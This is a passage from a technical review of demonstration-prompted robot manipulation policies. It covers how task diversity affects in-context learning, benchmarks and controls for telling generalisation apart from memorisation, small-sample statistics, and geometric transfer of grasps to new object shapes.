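### Many tasks with few demonstrations each

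ICRT's ablations compare whole datasets, which differ in several ways at once. Patel and colleagues varied the number of tasks directly, using their DrawAnything benchmark. Drawing suits this purpose because an empty board gives no hint of what to draw, and a computer can generate as many training tasks as the experiment needs. Their first comparison kept the total at 10,000 demonstrations. Huang and colleagues list the resulting errors on new drawings:

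| Training drawings | Demonstrations of each | Error on new drawings |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 9.5 pixels |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.1 pixels |
| 2,000 | 5 | 3.4 pixels |

Spreading the same number of demonstrations over four times as many drawings cut the error by almost two thirds. This is useful for planning data collection, because behaviour cloning usually involves recording each task many times.

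In a second comparison, Patel and colleagues kept five demonstrations per drawing and changed only the number of drawings. The policy could copy new drawings only after training on many different ones, and they report that the error kept falling until roughly 1,000 drawings. More drawings may still help beyond that point, because in the fixed-budget comparison the error fell by another third between 1,000 and 2,000 drawings, even with half as many demonstrations of each.

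The complexity of the training drawings also mattered. The generator builds each drawing from up to six parts, such as lines, ovals and curves. Policies trained only on drawings with one to three parts did poorly on complicated new ones. Training only on drawings with four to six parts gave the best results but required a much larger dataset.

The approach also worked on a real arm holding a marker. Patel and colleagues collected 200 drawings by hand, using a gripper with an iPhone mounted on it, and had a scripted controller produce 800 more. On six new drawings, with ten attempts at each, the policy had 47.9% less error than one given a picture of the finished drawing. The true advantage is probably larger, because the picture-guided policy often made near-random strokes, which can still get a moderate score if they roughly cover the right area.

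LIBERO-Gen, the team's other benchmark, tests tabletop tasks where the robot has far fewer choices to make. It has two versions:

- **Combination** has about 170 tasks. The robot must pick up one of two identical bowls and put it in a specified place. The ten held-out tasks pair a starting point and a destination that each appear in training, but never together. For example, the policy never trained on moving the bowl from the centre of the table to the cookie box, but nine of its training tasks started at the centre of the table and eight ended at the cookie box.
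- **Chain** has about 320 tasks, all in the scene from LIBERO's Goal suite. Most have two steps, such as turning on the stove and then putting the bowl on it. The ten held-out tasks join familiar steps in pairs that are absent from training.

Patel and colleagues compared demonstrations with written instructions, using the same action decoder for both. Success on the held-out tasks was higher with demonstrations, by 13.2% in Combination and 10.7% in Chain. The gain in Chain grew to 20.8% when they removed training tasks that start with the first step already done. Without those tasks, the policy might never have practised putting the wine bottle on the cabinet while a drawer was open. A demonstration shows how to do the second step in the changed scene, while a written instruction only names it.

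The Behavior Prompting Policy, when given demonstrations, also came close to π0.5, even though only π0.5 had large-scale pretraining. Patel and colleagues had fine-tuned π0.5 on the same tasks and instructed it in words. On the original LIBERO tasks, which the policies had trained on, demonstrations made almost no difference, with 97.5% success with demonstrations and 96.2% with language.

A few hundred tasks were therefore enough for demonstrations to help in LIBERO-Gen. The minimum could be lower, since these are just the numbers that Patel and colleagues trained on. Chain uses the same scene in which Xu and colleagues found that ICRT and ContextFlow, trained on seven tasks, almost never reached a held-out goal. The contrast suggests that the small number of training tasks contributed to that failure, but it doesn't show how much, because the two studies used different policies and held-out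 tasks.

### Three ways to fold a sweater

Training on several tasks in the same scene does not guarantee that a policy will follow its demonstration. Patel and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to fold a sweater's left sleeve, fold its right sleeve, or fold its bottom edge up to the top. The sweater always started flat, so the starting image did not show which fold to make. They recorded about 150 full demonstrations of each fold and about 1,000 corrections of errors. For testing, they recorded five new demonstrations of each fold and ran 25 attempts per fold.

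| Fold | Successes with language | Successes with a demonstration | Failures with a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sleeve | 24 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 4 dropped the sleeve, 2 made another fold |
| Right sleeve | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | None |
| Bottom up | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 6 folded the right sleeve, 4 switched to the left sleeve midway |

In 12 of the 16 failures with a demonstration, the robot competently made the wrong fold. In four attempts at the bottom-up fold, the right arm correctly took hold of the bottom edge, but the left arm folded the left sleeve. The policy could make all three folds but had trouble identifying from the demonstration which one to make.

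With only three tasks, the policy needs little information from its prompt, and three short instructions are easy to tell apart. Recordings also vary in length, background and the position of the sweater. Patel and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned accidental cues, such as a background that appeared more often with one fold. Training on hundreds of folds and garments should make such cues less useful and the movement more useful. The laundry experiment doesn't test this explanation, because it has no version with more folds, and it reports only one training run. But it does show that a demonstration can work worse than a short instruction, even for tasks the policy has practised.

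### Averaging over old tasks or solving new ones

A simpler problem makes it possible to calculate what a network should do with few or many training tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task has a hidden list of D numbers, w. The network receives up to 16 examples, each consisting of an input x and an output

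y = w·x + noise

and has to predict the output for the next input. During training, w always comes from a fixed set of M lists, w₁ to w_M. At test time, it is a new list drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution.

A network that minimises its training loss should estimate w as a weighted average of the training tasks:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i

p_i = exp(−E_i / 2σ²) / Σ_l exp(−E_l / 2σ²)

E_i is the total squared error that task i would make on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Training tasks that fit the examples well get most of the weight. The best estimate for new tasks is ridge regression, which doesn't use the list of training tasks at all:

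ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the example inputs, y their outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

The difference is easy to see when w is a single number. Suppose that the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the new task is w = 2, with one example, x = 1 and y = 2. The squared errors of the training tasks are 1 and 9, so almost all the weight goes to w = 1, and the weighted average is about 1. Ridge regression gives 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. After four such examples, ridge regression gives 8 / 4.25, or about 1.9, while the weighted average stays at about 1 because the added examples shift even more of the weight to w = 1, the training task nearest the new one.

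Raventós and colleagues found both behaviours in trained transformers. With eight numbers per task and up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely matched the weighted average, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, even though the weighted average would have given a lower training loss. With enough training tasks, it was nearly optimal on new ones.

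Extra training examples per task moved the network towards the weighted average and made it worse on new tasks, until the number of tasks passed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Beyond that, extra examples moved it towards ridge regression. The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of entries in w and was lower for a smaller network.

The wrong folds and the 87 attempts in which ContextFlow completed a goal from its training data both resemble the weighted average. Patel and colleagues note that their results follow the same trend. This resemblance doesn't show that robot policies have the same kind of threshold. The fixed-budget experiment can't show whether extra demonstrations of the same few tasks would do harm, because the number of drawings rose as the number of demonstrations per drawing fell.

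The threshold can't be applied directly to robots. Raventós and colleagues drew training and test tasks from one known distribution and trained on 128 million sequences, whereas the drawing policy had 10,000 demonstrations. Nobody knows how many numbers it takes to specify "put the bowl on the stove". Still, it seems plausible that more complex tasks require more training tasks. A new drawing can take almost any path, and the policy needed about 1,000 training drawings. ICRT worked with 29 training tasks, but its tests mainly required it to pick out an object and, sometimes, a container. Huang and colleagues suggest counting the distinct problems that a demonstration has to resolve, as well as the number of recordings.

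### Repetition within a sequence

The order of the training data can also affect whether a network uses its examples. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labelled images, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the label or find it among the eight examples. In sequences that Chan and colleagues call bursty, three of the eight examples showed the same character as the ninth image.

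The test used two characters absent from training, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so the network could get the answer only from the examples. Training on a larger share of bursty sequences made the network better at this test but worse at recalling memorised labels. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects. The network also used its examples more when a character could have different labels in different sequences but kept the same label within each one. In some runs, the network used its examples early in training but later relied more on memory.

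Robot researchers build burstiness into the training data rather than relying on useful repetitions to occur by chance. Fu and colleagues and Patel and colleagues always train with a prompt that shows the same task as the attempt. The finding about several labels is closer to the robot problem, because a character with several possible labels is much like a scene with several possible tasks. In both cases, the network needs the examples to choose between them. Robot policies that train for a long time on a few tasks may also shift back to relying on memory, but labelling characters is too different from controlling an arm to predict how large that risk is.

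*Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues, 2023) tested these ideas in video games, which are a step closer to robotics because one bad action can lead to a situation that the demonstration never showed. The researchers trained one transformer on sequences that each contained a single playthrough, and another on sequences that contained several playthroughs of the same level. Both trained on a game of connected rooms and then received one demonstration of a new game, a labyrinth. The transformer trained on several playthroughs per sequence scored 0.780 on average, and the other scored −0.323. Results on new games also improved with more training games and with more sequences that repeated a level.

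The games leave out much of what makes robot demonstrations hard to use. In the main tests, the network played the same level shown in its demonstrations, so the layout did not change. A robot has to cope with objects that have moved, and it has to produce continuous movements rather than choose a button.

### Generating the variety in simulation

Recording thousands of tasks on real robots is slow. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SynthICL*, trained a policy for real robots entirely on computer-generated images. Their generator, which builds on an earlier system called Instant Policy, works in four steps:

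1. It picks one or two tabletop objects from two libraries of 3D models and gives them random textures.
2. It chooses a series of waypoints around the objects, including points where the gripper closes or opens. Grasps come from a precomputed set that suits each object.
3. It places the objects at random and moves the gripper in straight lines from one waypoint to the next. When the gripper closes on an object, the software attaches the object to it. There is no simulation of forces or friction.
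4. It repeats the same waypoints, relative to the objects, with the objects in new positions. One recording becomes the demonstration and the other becomes the attempt that the policy learns to predict.

The gripper can do many different things with the same objects, so a policy often can't infer the task from the first image. This should make ignoring the demonstration a much less useful shortcut, although the generator also produces extra examples of common tasks such as pick-and-place, pushing and pouring. A policy might also rely on the demonstration too closely. The wrist camera's view at a grasp can be almost identical in both recordings, and the policy might learn to close the gripper only when the two images match. To prevent this, Qian and colleagues shifted the waypoints slightly at random.

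The training data needed workable grasps as well as variety. Qian and colleagues generated three million recordings for their real-robot policy. When they chose grasps at random instead of from the precomputed set, average success fell to around 10%. Many random grasps are impossible, or leave the object outside the wrist camera's view. More realistic images added 14 points over images from a simpler renderer.

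The tests covered 16 real tasks with 20 attempts each. The policy received one demonstration as images from three cameras at up to six moments, without the recorded actions. It succeeded in 79.1% of attempts. Instant Policy, which uses 3D point clouds instead of colour images, succeeded in 72.5%. Results ranged from 20 out of 20 for stacking bowls to 7 out of 20 for putting a scanner on its base. ICRT's architecture, trained on the same synthetic data and no real recordings, reached 45.0%. Its ability to do these tasks at all is further evidence that suitable training pairs can matter more than real images.

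In four of the tasks, the policy had to tell from the demonstration which burner to put the mug on, which cup or bowl to stack, or which of five holes to use. It succeeded in 70 of 80 attempts at these tasks, which would be hard to do without using the demonstration. Separate software made the tasks easier by isolating the objects in each image and blacking out the background.

The policy had trained only on 3D models, so the physical objects in the tests were new to it, but their categories may not have been. Qian and colleagues do not report whether the libraries of 3D models contained mugs, cups or bowls like the ones they tested. They describe generalisation to new tasks and new object positions, but report no test in which the demonstration showed one object and the robot had to handle another. The generated training data did not include this case either, because both recordings in a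 training pair use the same objects.

The way researchers pair recordings also limits what a demonstration can convey about technique. Patel and colleagues give the example of an object that the robot can grasp in two ways. If the training data groups both grasps under one task, the demonstration will often show one grasp while the target recording shows the other, and the policy learns to ignore which grasp the demonstration shows. For the robot to copy the grasp it is shown, the training data has to label the two grasps as separate tasks.

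## How can an experiment tell generalisation from memorisation?

Suppose a robot receives one demonstration of a mug going into a blue bowl, and then puts a different mug in the bowl. The policy may have adapted the demonstration to the new mug, but at least four other explanations fit the result, and each needs its own control to rule it out.

| Other explanation | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
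| The scene reveals the task | In training, scenes like this one always had the mug going into the blue bowl | Keep the scene and change or remove the demonstration |
| The object was in the training data | The policy trained on this very mug | Use objects absent from every stage of training |
| The demonstrated motion works unchanged | The new mug stands where the old one stood | Move the objects, and also test plain replay of the recorded commands |
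| The policy recalls a similar training trajectory | A training recording had a mug in almost the same place | Compare the robot's path with the paths in the training data |

Replay is the easiest to rule out, as long as the objects move far enough. A gripper that opens to 8 centimetres has a centimetre to spare on each side of a 6-centimetre mug, so a replayed grasp still works if the mug has moved by less than that. Plain replay would fail in the drawing tests by Patel and colleagues because the board has been turned since the demonstration. Replay can also serve as a baseline for a trained policy, and it can score highly. Xu and colleagues found that replay guided by image matching did better than ICRT and ContextFlow.

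### Changing the demonstration and the objects

Huang and colleagues propose separating use of the demonstration from transfer to new objects by varying both the demonstration and the objects. With the scene and the weights fixed, the policy receives a correct demonstration, no demonstration, or a conflicting demonstration of another task that is possible in the same scene. The experimenter then repeats all three conditions with a new manipulated object, a new receiving object, and both at once. Huang and colleagues do not report running this experiment. Xu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues tested conflicting demonstrations in simulation, but with the same objects throughout.

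The numbers in the table below are invented. Every demonstration shows a mug and two bowls. The mug goes into the blue bowl in the correct demonstration and into the red bowl in the conflicting one. The robot is then tested with either the same objects, a ladle instead of the mug, boxes of the same colours instead of the bowls, or both substitutions. Each condition has 100 attempts, and the table shows how often the object ended up in each container.

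| Objects in front of the robot | Correct demonstration: blue | No demonstration: blue | Conflicting demonstration: blue | Conflicting demonstration: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug and bowls | 80 | 40 | 10 | 75 |
| Ladle and bowls | 60 | 35 | 15 | 55 |
| Mug and boxes | 70 | 40 | 15 | 65 |
| Ladle and boxes | 45 | 33 | 30 | 35 |

Differences within a row measure how much the robot uses the prompt. With the mug and bowls, swapping the demonstration reduces blue placements from 80 to 10, an effect of 70 points. The correct demonstration adds 40 points compared with no demonstration, which leaves the robot to guess between the bowls.

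Differences between rows measure object transfer. Replacing the mug with the ladle lowers success with the correct demonstration from 80 to 60, but the ladle may be harder to hold, or the policy may fail to relate it to the mug in the demonstration. The conflicting condition helps to separate these causes. Adding its two columns shows that the robot got the mug into one of the bowls in 85 attempts and the ladle in 70, so the ladle was somewhat harder to handle. With both substitutes, the robot still completed a placement in 65 attempts, but swapping the demonstration changed the number of blue placements by only 15, so most of the loss comes from failing to apply the demonstration to the new objects.

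Changing one object at a time would have missed part of this problem. Changing only the ladle reduced the effect of the demonstration by 25 points, and changing only the boxes reduced it by 15. When both were changed, the remaining effect was 15 points, half the 30 expected if the two reductions simply added up.

A policy that ignored its demonstration and always chose the blue container could get the same scores in the first column. Testing only with correct demonstrations could therefore make it appear to have transferred the task to a ladle and a box. Repeating the experiment with red as the correct answer would reveal a fixed preference for blue.

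Several other details affect whether the comparison is fair:

- Any written instruction has to stay the same across demonstrations, or contain no information about which task to do. Otherwise the robot might follow the words.
- The robot must be capable of the task. Huang and colleagues suggest a version in which the target is fully specified, to check whether the robot can carry it out at all.
- Irrelevant changes to the demonstration should have no effect. In Huang and colleagues' example of packing parts, showing a different number of parts should change how many the robot takes, but a different demonstrator should not.
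- Some distractors should look like the demonstrated object but be unsuitable for the job. If the only new object on the table is the right one, a policy can succeed by grasping whatever is there.

Removing the demonstration is also an imperfect control. If a policy always received a demonstration in training, an empty prompt is unfamiliar, and the policy may fail for that reason rather than because it lacks information. A conflicting demonstration avoids this problem because it is a normal input with a correct response.

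### When the policy doesn't need the prompt

LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used in many of the comparisons so far, shows how much these controls matter. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. They also built a deliberately simple policy with about 90 million weights, no language encoder and no large-scale robot pretraining. It used the task number to look up a learned vector instead of taking an instruction as input.

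| LIBERO suite | Simple policy | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |

Jiang and colleagues trained this policy separately for each suite and reported the best of several saved versions, so its scores are somewhat inflated. They still show that a policy can do very well on LIBERO without understanding instructions. Because the policy is given a task number, the scores don't show that it could identify the task from the scene alone. A demonstration could serve the same purpose as the task number. If a policy uses the recording only to recognise which of ten trained tasks it shows, it can score highly without being able to learn an eleventh. The simple policy did much worse on some other benchmarks, including RoboCasa's kitchen tasks, where it scored 18.8% compared with the best published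 result of 79.2%.

Removing the instruction is a better test of whether a policy can identify the task from the scene alone. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports that LIBERO's Object suite has ten scenes with one task each, and that eight of the nine scenes in the Long suite have only one task. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so a policy without instructions should do much worse there. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) found this pattern. Without language, success in the Goal suite fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten tasks. Success in the other suites fell by at most 11.2 points.

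Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, then tested conflicting instructions. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but uses instructions for other tasks that are possible in those scenes, such as moving an object that was only part of the background in training. The first two columns below come from standard LIBERO and the last two from LIBERO-CF.

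| Policy | Normal instruction | No instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

When given a new instruction, π0.5 was more than four times as likely to complete the training task as the new one. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, almost never did the new task. π0 also did the training task far more often than the new one, even though it did badly when given no instruction. Doing badly with an empty prompt therefore doesn't show that a policy relies on language. The empty prompt may simply have been too unlike π0's training data.

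Only some of the failures on LIBERO-CF came from ignoring the instruction. Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the training task but kept the new instruction the same. Average success across the three policies rose from 20% to 40%, so the old object had clearly been drawing them away from the new task. But even without it, they failed in 60% of attempts.

Fang and colleagues then used the gap between the two conditions to improve the policies. At each step, they computed

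a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

where a₁ is the action predicted with the instruction, a₀ the action predicted without it, and ω a number that sets how strongly to amplify the difference. Suppose the policy would move 4 centimetres left without an instruction and 2 centimetres left with one. With ω = 3, the result is 2 centimetres to the right. This raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% when a separately trained network without language supplied a₀. The same calculation could in principle amplify a demonstration, but Fang and colleagues tested only instructions.

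### When objects change or move

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the scene as well as the instruction. When a can of soup replaced a bottle of salad dressing, a policy that was told to pick up the dressing picked up the soup instead. When the bottle was removed, the gripper closed on the empty space where it usually stood. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the target was moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units.

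Zhou and colleagues describe this as rote memorisation. This plausibly explains the grasp at empty space, but the soup test is harder to interpret because no dressing was available. The policy had no correct action to take, and reaching for the nearest match was not unreasonable. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a later extension of the benchmark, describes much the same failures but cautions that they don't establish memorisation on their own.

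Zhou and colleagues scored the policies on mild changes to an object's colour, texture and size, but not on new categories of object. The policies performed better with these changes than with moved objects. This is weak evidence that they recognised the altered objects, because a policy that grasps whatever is in the usual place would also handle a change of colour.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% in the original scenes, 92.4% with a new background, 77.1% with a changed object layout, 59.7% with a changed camera view and 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. The layout changes added distractors or moved the target, but never replaced the target with a different object. When Fei and colleagues separated these two changes, several policies' scores fell little with added distractors but much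 more when the target moved.

In another test, Fei and colleagues asked for a different object already in the scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task, which agrees with the LIBERO-CF results. Fei and colleagues' results with a blank instruction are harder to reconcile with those of Fang and colleagues, even though both groups tested OpenVLA-OFT. Fei and colleagues report a large drop in success only in the Long suite, whereas Fang and colleagues found 85.0% success in that suite and 10.0% in the Goal suite. Fang and colleagues' results fit the arrangement of the scenes better.

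A policy can do worse under changed conditions because it generalises poorly beyond its training data or because it has fitted a narrow part of that data. To separate these causes, Jiang and colleagues made changes that stayed within the range of the training data. The standard test on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, always puts the blocks in the same places, although their positions vary in training. Drawing new positions from the training range reduced the number of tasks completed in a row by X-VLA, a vision-language-action model, from 4.17 to 3.14 out of five. On LIBERO, drawing new starting states in the usual way changed success by less than a percentage point for the three policies tested. Those policies had therefore not just memorised the test's starting states, although the usual variation in LIBERO is small.

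Newer policies are more robust. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 succeeded in 80.0% of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without training on them, compared with 96.8% on standard LIBERO. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own model scored 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points higher than π0.5. The 17 policies tested on *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which is harder, scored 63.8% to 98.5% under normal conditions but 33.9% to 71.2% when something had changed before the attempt began.

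All these policies received instructions in words, so the tests don't measure how well a policy uses a demonstration. They do show which changes can make a policy fail even when its task is clear. If a policy prompted with a demonstration fails after the camera moves, it may still have inferred the task correctly.

### Is the robot repeating its training data?

A policy can also react to its surroundings without producing any new movement. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup. The cup was in a different position each time, on a regular grid with a gap in the middle. They then tested the policy with the cup between those positions.

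To measure repetition, they compared the path of the robot with the recorded ones:

S = 1 − (distance to the nearest training path) / (distance between the two nearest training paths)

A score of 1 means the robot repeated a recording exactly, and 0.5 means its path lay halfway between two recordings. If the robot stays an average of 1 centimetre from one recorded path, and the next recorded path is 10 centimetres from that one, the score is 0.9.

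The policy's scores stayed close to 1. When the cup was between training positions, the policy reproduced one of the neighbouring recordings almost exactly instead of blending them. Even when He and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy produced a movement from its training data.

He and colleagues then built a policy that explicitly looks up memorised actions. It converts the current images and the gripper's position into a vector, finds the most similar vector in the training data and plays back the actions recorded there. This lookup table matched the diffusion policy's 100% success at the trained positions, and selected its actions in about 0.009 seconds, compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy. It can also stop the robot when nothing in the training data is similar enough.

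High success near the training positions is therefore weak evidence of generalisation, even for a policy that responds to live images. This result may not hold for other tasks or larger datasets, since the experiment used a single task with 30 recordings, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small datasets. In a toy problem, they trained a large diffusion network to produce points on the outline of a star. The network reproduced its training points when it had 20 of them, but learned the outline when it had 100,000.

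The Behavior Prompting Policy, which also uses a diffusion decoder, had far more varied training. It could not get a low error on its hand-drawn test figures by repeating one complete training drawing, although it could still join familiar strokes. A useful test for a prompted policy would measure how far the robot's path is from both the demonstrated path and the nearest training path. If the robot is following a new demonstration, its path should usually be closer to the demonstrated one, after allowing for the moved objects.

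### Has the policy met this object before?

It is difficult to know whether a test object is new to a large robot model. Huang and colleagues note that when the pretraining data is undisclosed, this remains uncertain even if an experiment has shown that the policy uses its prompt. A company can search its own data, as Generalist did for its model GEN-1.5, but outside researchers usually can't.

An object can also be new to one part of a policy and familiar to another. ICRT's robot training data did not include the two toy dogs used in its tests, but Fu and colleagues had pretrained its vision encoder partly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that includes many breeds of dog. The encoder had almost certainly processed pictures of similar shapes. Researchers can therefore often claim only that an object was absent from the robot data, not that it was new to the whole policy.

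A small policy can also look general when its training data is close to the test. The SimplerEnv benchmark simulates a real robot setup, and policies usually train on real recordings before being tested in the simulator. X-VLA, which had broad pretraining, succeeded in 92 of 96 attempts. Jiang and colleagues instead trained a small network for each task on 120 scripted demonstrations, recorded in the simulator under nearly the same conditions as the test, and these networks succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts. Because the benchmark doesn't limit training data, the score alone can't show whether a policy has transferred from real images to simulated ones.

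VIMA-Bench, a simulated benchmark published in 2023, avoided much of this uncertainty by fixing the training tasks as well as the test tasks. Its prompts combine words and images, and it has four levels of novelty:

1. familiar objects in new positions
2. familiar objects and textures in new combinations
3. new objects and textures
4. new kinds of task

VIMA-Bench separates its tests into levels, so good results with new positions can't hide poor results with new objects. But Patel and colleagues point out that it tests rearrangement with a fixed set of movements, and that its prompts describe objects and don't include a full recording of what the robot sensed and did. Even its hardest level therefore doesn't test whether a policy can copy an unfamiliar movement.

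A substitution experiment is still useful when we don't know whether an object was in the training data. If the demonstration shows a mug and the robot has a ladle, the policy has to relate the two, even if it was trained on both. The result is evidence about transfer from one object to another, but it can't show that the policy would work on an object that wasn't in its training data.

### How much a few attempts can show

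Ten attempts leave a wide range of possible success rates. For a measured rate p over n attempts, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. Six successes in ten attempts give an interval of about 31% to 83%, and 29 in 40 give about 57% to 84%. When ContextFlow put a kiwi in the basket in four of ten attempts, the interval was about 17% to 69%.

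The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true when many of them use the same object. ICRT succeeded in 4% of attempts with the milk carton and 96% with the tomato sauce, an average of 50%. If all 100 attempts were independent, the interval would be 40% to 60%, but that interval is almost useless for predicting the success rate with a third object.

A common correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ measures how similar the results are within a task. Suppose, for illustration, that the 29 successes in 40 came from four tasks with ten attempts each, and that ρ is 0.3. The 40 attempts then provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 43% to 90%. Supporting a claim about new objects in general requires testing more objects, because repeating attempts on the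 same few won't narrow this uncertainty much.

Starting both conditions from the same positions makes comparisons more precise. For one task, Jiang and colleagues' test statistic becomes

Z = d / √[n(s − d²/n)/(n − 1)]

where n is the number of starting positions, s is how many of them gave different outcomes in the two conditions, and d is the number of these won by one condition minus the number won by the other. At the usual 5% level, evidence that one condition is better requires Z above about 1.64.

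In an invented example, a policy succeeds from 14 of 20 starting positions with a demonstration and from 8 without one. If the demonstration turned six failures into successes and no successes into failures, Z is 2.85. If it turned 12 failures into successes and six successes into failures, the totals are the same but Z is 1.45. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper publishes only the two success rates.

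Jiang and colleagues applied this reasoning to claimed improvements over the previous best result. From the published scores, they could prove that 19.8% of the claimed improvements on LIBERO were statistically significant, compared with 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. Many of the other LIBERO claims may be correct, but the papers don't report enough to check.

*Benchmarking in Manipulation Research* (2015), an early guide to testing robots on household objects, recommends giving points for intermediate steps because a pass-or-fail score discards information. But averaging those points can hide how often the robot completed the task. ICRT scored 65% in pick-and-place, where a correct pick alone earned half a point, so it could have completed anywhere from 30% to 65% of the attempts.

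Reporting the steps separately avoids this. Fang and colleagues recorded both whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot finished the task. On new spatial instructions, π0 touched the right object in 70.9% of attempts but finished the task in only 34.4%. For a demonstration-prompted policy, the touch rate would help to show whether it had picked out the right object, and the success rate whether it could carry out the movement.

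### Who runs the comparison

Most results for older policies now come from researchers presenting a competing one, who have more reason to tune their own method than to improve a baseline. Even without bad faith, a retrained baseline can score very differently from one study to the next, as ICRT did in the Goal suite.

Using a released policy removes only some of this variation. Fang and colleagues and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* both tested official versions of π0, but the former measured 94.2% on standard LIBERO and the latter reports 63.8% under normal conditions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested only eight of the 40 tasks, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% in both studies. Different versions or settings may be responsible.

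Researchers can make a baseline fairer by changing one component at a time, as Patel and colleagues did by keeping the same action decoder. This shows the value of a demonstration more clearly than comparing two policies with different decoders and pretraining.

Independent evaluation addresses the conflict of interest more directly. In RoboArena, launched in 2025, evaluators at several universities compare pairs of policies on real robots without knowing which is which. The evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes, so developers can't tune a policy to a fixed test. RoboArena originally tested policies that take instructions in words. To test demonstration prompts the same way, evaluators would need to record a correct and a conflicting demonstration for each scene, then choose substitute objects that the developers had not seen.

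## How is a demonstrated movement transferred to an object of a different shape?

A grasp demonstrated on a narrow mug will miss the handle of a wide one unless the robot adjusts it. Several methods base this adjustment on measured 3D geometry instead of leaving it to an end-to-end policy. Depth cameras record the distance to the surface at each pixel, and software converts these distances into a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the visible surfaces. Some methods then calculate the new movement with a formula, while others pass the points to a trained policy.

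### Moving the demonstration with the object

The simplest formula keeps the gripper in the same place relative to the object. Huang and colleagues write it as

T_E^new = T_O^new (T_O^demo)⁻¹ T_E^demo

Each T is a pose, meaning a position and an orientation. E stands for the gripper and O for the object. The product (T_O^demo)⁻¹ T_E^demo is the demonstrated gripper pose as measured from the object, and T_O^new carries it over to where the object is now. For positions on a flat table, the rule becomes

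p_new = o_new + R(p_demo − o_demo)

where p is the gripper's position, o is the object's centre and R is the rotation of the object between the two scenes.

Suppose the demonstrated mug is centred at (40, 20), in centimetres, and the gripper closes on its handle at (46, 20), an offset of (6, 0) from the centre. The mug then moves to (10, 30) and turns 90 degrees anticlockwise. The rotation changes the offset to (0, 6), so the new grasp position is (10, 36). The gripper also has to turn by 90 degrees.

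The formula fails when a wider mug is put in the same place. The first mug had a radius of 4 centimetres, so the gripper, 6 centimetres from the centre, held the handle 2 centimetres outside the wall. The new mug has a radius of 6.5 centimetres and a handle of the same size, so the right grasp position is 8.5 centimetres from the centre, at (10, 38.5). The formula still gives (10, 36), and the gripper hits the mug. Scaling the offset with the radius gives 9.75 centimetres, which is too far. No single scale is right for both the handle and the body, because only the body has grown.

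The formula also needs the right reference object. When a robot picks up a mug and places it on a bowl, the grasp should be defined relative to the mug and the placement relative to the bowl. Huang and colleagues note that choosing the reference is part of interpreting the task, and that the formula assumes the reference object stays still during that part of the movement.

### Replaying the closest of a thousand recordings

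Many household tasks tolerate errors of a centimetre or two, so rigid alignment can work on new objects without adapting to their shape. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, tested how far this goes. Their system, MT3, keeps a library of recordings and handles a request in three steps:

1. It uses the written request, such as "pick up mug", to find all recordings of that skill. A trained network then compares point clouds and selects the recording whose object is most similar in shape and pose.
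2. It estimates how the object's pose differs from the recording, applies the formula to the first recorded gripper pose, and plans a path there.
3. It replays the recorded gripper velocities, with no correction from the camera.

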